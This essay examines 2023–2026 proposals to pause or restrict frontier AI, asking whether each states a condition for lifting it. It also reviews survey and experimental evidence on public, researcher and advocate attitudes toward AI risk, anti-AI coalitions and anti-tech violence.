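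So a demand that fails the test is a ban, but it isn't necessarily a sign of technoconservatism, and we have to ask its supporters for their reasons. If they would change their minds if they learned they were wrong about the danger, their objection is still about risk. They could make this clearer by adding a condition for lifting the ban, even one they never expect anybody to meet. In 2024 a group of scientists did this for mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which our immune systems might fail to recognise. The group, some of whom had worked towards making mirror bacteria, wrote in *Science* that nobody should create them unless compelling evidence emerged that they wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous.

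Adding a clause like that takes little effort, and it helps people who fear a technology show that they aren't simply against it. A campaigner who refuses to add one, even for an outcome she considers impossible, gives her critics reason to suspect that she has some other objection.

### Six proposals

Calls to restrict AI differ so much that the word "pause" doesn't describe them all. The table covers five proposals and a lawsuit. The consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed the suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November 2026. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the court order they want. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises all five principles that Amodei wants in law, including the waiting period and the safety thresholds.

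| Proposal | What it restricts | For how long | What would lift it | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | "At least 6 months" | The end of the period, which labs would use to write protocols making systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" | Yes, though "at least" leaves the end open |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | No fixed term | "Broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" | Yes on safety; the public could still refuse a safe system |
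| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet; it is a request for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" | Not applicable | Not applicable | There is no restriction to test |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones; training or deploying models that fall short on safety | 60 to 90 days for each new model; no fixed term for the safety thresholds | The end of the wait; gains in safety and security that match the gains in capability | Yes |
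| PauseAI's demands | Training the most powerful general AI systems | No fixed term | Knowing how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control | Yes, but the standard is vague |
| Lawsuit by Public Citizen and others, November 2026 | Developing or deploying anything more capable than each company's best system on the filing date; letting AI run research into more capable systems by itself | No stated term | No stated condition | No |

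"Pause Giant AI Experiments," the 2023 open letter, called for a pause of at least six months and stated its purpose. It also made a more open-ended demand, that labs develop powerful AI only once "we are confident" that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. Anyone could check whether six months had passed, but the second condition is much vaguer because it depends on who "we" are.

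PauseAI's condition has a similar weakness. Researchers could learn how to build a system safely, but the campaign would strengthen its demand by describing the experiments or results that would persuade it. The 2025 statement at least identifies whose judgement counts, though a scientific consensus can take a long time to form and a few determined dissenters can make it look incomplete.

The July 2026 letter, signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, is the easiest to misreport. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, it didn't call for a stop or a pause. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed while admitting that he didn't know whether or when anyone would need to slow down. His colleague Micah Carroll was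 more worried, and thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban". Critics can fairly point out that governments are more likely to slow AI development once they have the means, but wanting that option isn't the same as opposing the technology.

In September a group of state lawmakers went further, calling on the labs in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) to agree on a pace and keep to it until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems. That is a condition, but somebody would have to work out how to measure it, because progress on safety and progress on capability don't come in the same units.

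Amodei's plan is the mildest of the restrictive proposals. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". The waiting period in his plan ends after a set time even if nobody has learned anything, so only the threshold rule works as a precaution. That rule would let regulators block a model until its developer had improved its safety enough. Whether this would become another nuclear-style approval system depends on who sets the thresholds and whether they have to consider the benefits of the models they block.

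Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of only 14 days for its own models, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that it may lengthen this. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of both a 14-day and a 60-day wait, using a model of how AI might speed up its own development. The 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and the 60-day wait by about four months. The delays are small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates depend on the model of AI development used, but they make it hard to describe a two-month wait as an attempt to stop progress.

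Some people who fear AI think Dario Amodei's offer to pace the frontier is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. Stopping in fog is still a precaution, since the driver can go on when it clears.

As written, the lawsuit comes closest to opposition. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs list developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence among five practices they call unlawful. They want to freeze each company's systems at the level reached on the day of filing, and they have offered no reason why that level should be the permanent limit. Florida seeks less in its motion against OpenAI, which would stop the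 company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI could continue if it accepted an overseer.

The plaintiffs' reasons are about danger, however. They argue in the complaint that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and no realistic plan to prevent further harm. Lawyers asking a court to stop unlawful conduct also don't usually explain how the defendant might resume it. Under California law, a judge can change or end an injunction if the facts behind it change materially, so a company that learned to control its systems could go back to court and ask for this. But it would have to persuade a judge without knowing in advance what evidence would be enough.

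Public Citizen could remove much of the doubt by saying what evidence would lead it to support lifting the freeze. It has campaigned against nuclear power since the 1970s, so people who fear that AI will be held back as nuclear power was have good reason to ask.

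## What is known about who worries and whom they ally with

Critics say that people who worry about advanced AI dislike technology. Defenders sometimes answer that AI safety advocates, who campaign or do research to keep AI under control, like technology more than the average person does. Both sides make these claims confidently, although campaigners' attitudes to technology are harder to see than their demands.

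A survey could test both claims by asking the same people how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and what they think of nuclear power, genetically modified crops and other technologies unrelated to AI. Nobody seems to have published one. The existing evidence is indirect, and it differs for the public, AI researchers and safety advocates.

### What the public thinks

Critics can find some support in studies of the public. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and found that concern about AI varied with trust in science, experience of tools such as ChatGPT, and whether people preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation. But the survey measured concern about applications of AI, which people can have without expecting a catastrophe.

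Palm and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which "techno-skepticism" strongly predicted whether people supported the use of AI. The study's measure of this combined statements such as "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies" with the complaint that new technologies are more about profits than better lives. This mixes technophobia with scepticism about the benefits of technology. An engineer who loves gadgets but distrusts the companies that sell them would agree only with the complaint about profits. The combined score therefore doesn't show whether people opposed AI because they disliked technology.

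In another American study, which its researchers described in DC Journal, people's general views of technology predicted their positions on policies such as regulating AI better than their political party did. This is probably the best evidence for the critics, but general views could still be a weak predictor if party predicts very little.

In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 American adults to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). In *Study Report*, Travis M. found that people's politics, age and education didn't predict their overall concern. Women and people who called themselves spiritual were slightly more concerned, but all the characteristics in the model together explained only 8% of the variation in concern.

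Superintelligence ranked 13th of the 16 concerns, well behind misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, although the average answer was still above "somewhat concerned". Concern about superintelligence had a notable correlation only with spirituality, and that correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the differences in concern between people. Some respondents may have objected to superintelligence for reasons like the religious conservative's, but neither religiosity nor political conservatism showed a similar correlation.

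People who worried about one of the 16 problems also tended to worry about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48 between any two. This could reflect a general dislike of technology, or it could arise because some people give high answers to any question about worry. The study included no questions about other technologies or unrelated worries such as crime, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

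British adults feel more positive about some technologies than others. In June 2026 the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 of them for a report on resistance to AI. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 51% felt positive about wind turbines and 29% about AI. Dislike of technology in general can't explain this 22-point gap. But these are figures for the whole sample, so they don't show whether the people who dislike AI are also less positive about turbines, and people may like turbines because of climate change.

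In the same survey, 52% thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 48% in October 2023, and 42% said they deliberately limited their use of it, including some who were positive about AI. The most common reason for limiting use was concern about privacy, security and compliance, which 29% chose. Another 22% preferred to keep working as they do now. That preference is the closest thing to technoconservatism in these findings, but people can want to keep their own way of working without wanting society to preserve its way of life.

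Baby boomers were more likely to describe themselves as angry and nervous about AI, while Generation Z, the youngest group, tended to choose words such as "confident" and "excited". Yet Generation Z thought AI had more risks than benefits, and they were more likely both to use it regularly and to limit their use. Measuring only nervousness would have missed much of their concern.

These British figures do not cover extinction, and the best-known American figures that do are older. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023, soon after the letter calling for a six-month pause. It estimated that 9% of the population thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. When asked for the likeliest cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. In their daily lives, 72% worried little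 or not at all about AI's effects.

In the same poll, 51% of adults supported a pause on some AI research, while 48% expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good. So at least 20% supported a pause without expecting AI to do more harm than good. They may all have expected an even balance or had no opinion, so the figures don't show that any optimists wanted a pause. People who expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. Pessimism about AI was therefore associated with support for a pause, but the poll didn't measure whether respondents were pessimistic about anything else.

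The people who dismissed the danger weren't mostly enthusiasts for technology either. Later in 2023 the same organisation asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 36% of those who disagreed said other priorities were more important, 23.4% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said it wasn't a threat yet. Only 8.8% mentioned AI's benefits. One respondent thought extinction was not close because Siri couldn't reliably take down text messages.

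### Ignorance, and other technologies

A related theory holds that people fear AI because they don't understand it. Hilliard and two colleagues argued in 2024 that lack of education about AI is one of the greatest causes of fear that it will wipe us out. Two of the three worked for an AI company, Holistic AI, but that doesn't make their argument wrong. Palm and colleagues cite German research in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and more benefits.

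But Travis M. found no relationship between concern and how much people said they knew about AI. Half the participants also read longer descriptions of each problem, with examples, and their average concern was only 0.14 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. People can misjudge their own knowledge, and only ten participants called themselves experts, so this evidence is weak too. It does suggest that a paragraph of explanation won't make many people much more or less worried.

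Using AI may matter more than knowing about it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports separate surveys of AI researchers and the public about AI that could have experiences of its own. In the public survey, people who used generative AI more were less inclined to think such AI would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without experiences. Using AI may have reassured them, or people who already feared AI may have avoided using it.

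The closest parallel from another technology is opposition to genetic modification (GM). *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* reports that 92 of 105 people with strongly negative views of GM were not strongly negative on questions about trust in science and hype about it. The other 13 were still more than chance would predict, so a few people seem to object to GM out of a wider distrust, while most object to GM in particular. Worry about AI could follow the same pattern, but this would need to be checked.

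Humanist Perspectives summarises a survey which found the American public very concerned about AI's risks, including extinction, and generally opposed to using AI and robotics to enhance human beings. Bioconservatives would recognise the second objection. These findings don't show that the two attitudes are related. If 60% of people held each attitude and the two were unrelated, 36% would still hold both. Only a comparison of individuals could show that people who fear extinction are more opposed to enhancement than everyone else.

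### AI researchers

Dislike of technology probably doesn't explain why some people who build AI for a living worry about it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Ignorance probably doesn't explain the worry either, although knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting catastrophe.

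*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* found that researchers who used generative AI more were keener for developers to try to build systems with experiences of their own. This was the only significant link with AI use among researchers, and their use had no significant link with how dangerous they thought such systems would be. Whether AI will escape control is a slightly different question, but the result is a reason not to assume that findings about the public also hold for researchers.

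Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) also studied why experts worry, by examining their arguments. In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, they used several language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They classified each premise as a claim about current facts, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction and judged that 82% reached contradictory conclusions.

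The speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what today's systems can do. They disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. Values and definitions mattered much more when guests discussed relationships with AI companions. They disagreed, for example, about whether relief from loneliness counts as a good if an artificial partner provides it, which is close to the question the religious conservative would ask.

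This counts against the critics, but podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and not all of them are AI researchers. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, so the language models had to infer them. Someone who dislikes technology could still argue entirely from forecasts. The researchers note that they studied the reasons people gave, which may differ from their actual reasons.

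### Safety advocates

There is surprisingly little evidence that safety advocates are unusually fond of technology. The description fits the movement's transhumanist founders, and Yudkowsky and Soares still champion nuclear energy and human enhancement. But those are prominent individuals, and nobody seems to have asked both a good sample of advocates and the public the same questions about technology.

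It is hard to decide whom to survey. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists But Its Impact Is Uncertain* argues that the community can't be precisely defined. Its members have more detailed and dire fears than the many Americans who vaguely expect AI to be bad for society, but some of them worry mostly about social or political harm. Researchers at AI companies are probably more enthusiastic about technology than people at a PauseAI march, and either group could call itself the AI safety community.

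*Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews from 2024, shows that people inside the movement disagree about stopping AI. Some interviewees listed "advocating for an unhelpful pause to AI development" among the movement's mistakes, which makes it harder to treat all of it as a campaign against AI. The interviews can't show how common that opinion was, because the interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion and seniority, and nobody from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available.

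### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics of AI instead complain that safety advocates draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that stories of catastrophe obscure conflicts over energy, water, labour and surveillance, and give industry insiders more authority than democratic debate.

Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this complaint in 2024. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants read five news headlines about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI could do. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. The third included all these ratings.

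The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people still thought more likely. In one experiment, participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the 69 hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi had registered in advance, and it didn't recur in the larger experiment that followed.

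*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post sympathetic to AI safety, takes the experiments to show that the complaint "simply is not true". That is about right for individuals reading a few headlines, and it fits the Clearer Thinking finding that people's worries about AI rise and fall together. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings a year might spend six on extinction, leaving four for everything else, even if its members cared no less about discrimination.

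### The alliances of 2026

In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, the writer Sun describes a growing coalition against AI. Unions fear for jobs, social conservatives dislike AI companions, environmentalists fight data centres, and defenders of states' rights don't want the federal government to override state laws on AI. None of these objections depends on believing that AI could cause human extinction.

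A mother writing in Deseret News offers one example of conservative thinking within this coalition. She was answering the commentator Ben Shapiro, who had treated public resistance to AI and data centres as proof that "the Left hates innovation". She replies that the Luddites "don't sound all that radical. They sound conservative." She worries about her children's attention spans and creativity, her 17-year-old son's chances of meaningful work, and a data centre using water during a drought, and she is glad that many people on the left share these concerns. She doesn't think anyone can realistically stop AI, and asks for sensible limits.

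She also quotes the 2023 pause letter and mentions that AI's own creators warn of its dangers. But she asks whether a technology is good before asking whether it is efficient, and proof that developers could control a superintelligence wouldn't answer the first question. She uses safety researchers' argument for a cause that many of them don't share.

The coalition's broad aims are popular. In polling published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 80% of American voters preferred its vision of AI, including 73% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters, and 10% chose the alternative. However, the preferred description combined human control, protection for children, privacy and accountable companies, while the alternative offered speed and light rules. A voter who cared only about her children's privacy would therefore have chosen the same answer as one who feared extinction.

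Some critics of AI don't want to ally with people who fear extinction. Hanna and Bender (2026) present a podcast that mocks AI hype, and in 2023 they called for attention to AI's real harms over "end-of-humanity hype". Some safety advocates are still looking for new allies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement has shut the public out by design and may need to give up some control of its message to benefit from public anger. If it gives up that control, its founders' love of technology will be a less reliable guide to its demands.

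Conservatives may also worry about AI without wanting less of it. Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, finds that Fox News presents AI risk mainly as a threat from China, as overreach by "the Left" and as something for individuals to manage. A viewer who fears that China will win the race might want America to build AI faster. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of coverage in six countries, also found right-leaning outlets reporting fears that governments would "make AI woke". In the Clearer Thinking study, though, conservatives were no more concerned than other people about ideological bias in AI, slightly less concerned about inequality and discrimination, and no more or less concerned about superintelligence.

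### Lawful resistance and violence

Kate Devlin leads the institute at King's College London that produced the survey on resistance to AI. In *Down with AI doom*, Devlin (2026) calls herself a tech optimist up to the point where she has to explain AI's dark side. She encourages people to use their power as consumers and citizens, and her examples are all ordinary democratic methods: copyright lawsuits, marches against data centres and letters to members of Parliament.

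A few people have turned to violence. They may share a target with peaceful protesters, such as a data centre, but the protesters accept that they may lose. In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) examines recent attacks on data centres and the firebombing of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's house. He notes that violence against technology is much older than today's AI, and he warns against treating legitimate concerns as a security problem. GNET, the research network that published his article, also attributes the spread of hostility to AI to legitimate grievances, but warns that some stories about technology may lead to violence.

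The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) finds that people who resisted technology in the past saw it as a threat to their livelihoods, to their connection with nature and one another, or to humanity's existence. These three themes roughly match the worries of the trade unionist, the religious conservative and the transhumanist. ICCT associates a particularly violent strain of extremism with the third theme, which should trouble people who fear extinction. Someone who believes that everyone will die may persuade himself that any means of preventing it is justified. However, transhumanists do not share the aim of the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, who wanted to dismantle industrial society.

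Researchers disagree about what pushes people towards violence. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, is concerned about apocalyptic talk, and opens with a documentary trailer in which leading technology industry figures predict disaster. Experts quoted by Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, instead point to talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive, which can make people desperate. *Beyond Misuse* argues that AI itself creates conditions for political violence, for example by reordering labour markets.

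If Abrams is right, people who warn about extinction have reason to choose their words carefully, as Atkinson said in 2016. But the same would apply to executives who tell workers that AI will replace them whether they like it or not. Nobody has a good count, either, of how many attackers feared extinction and how many were angry about something else.

### What an alliance can show

A safety researcher who signs a statement with a union and a church doesn't have to share their views on anything else. Similarly, a birdwatcher worried about geese and a hotel owner worried about a rival resort can petition together against a new airport. Their petition isn't evidence that the hotel owner cares about birds. To learn what the researcher thinks of technology, we would have to ask her about technologies on which she and her allies disagree.

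Her allies may still matter to the argument by effect, which concerns what a campaign achieves. Suppose a county votes on banning data centres, and 45% of voters support the ban because of water and noise, while another 10% support it because they fear superintelligence. The ban passes only because of that 10%. They may have blocked servers that hospitals would have used to read scans, while the company they fear trains its next model in another county. In that case, the critics would be right that people who favour technology had helped to obstruct it, and the worriers would have gained almost no safety.

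If the 45% had been 55%, the ban would have passed without the worriers. People who live near a planned data centre can object to its water use without having heard of superintelligence. Worriers can also stay out of a broad campaign and support only a narrow restriction on the most powerful systems. To measure how much worriers help opponents of technology, researchers would need to compare votes in similar places where campaigns did and didn't include warnings about extinction.
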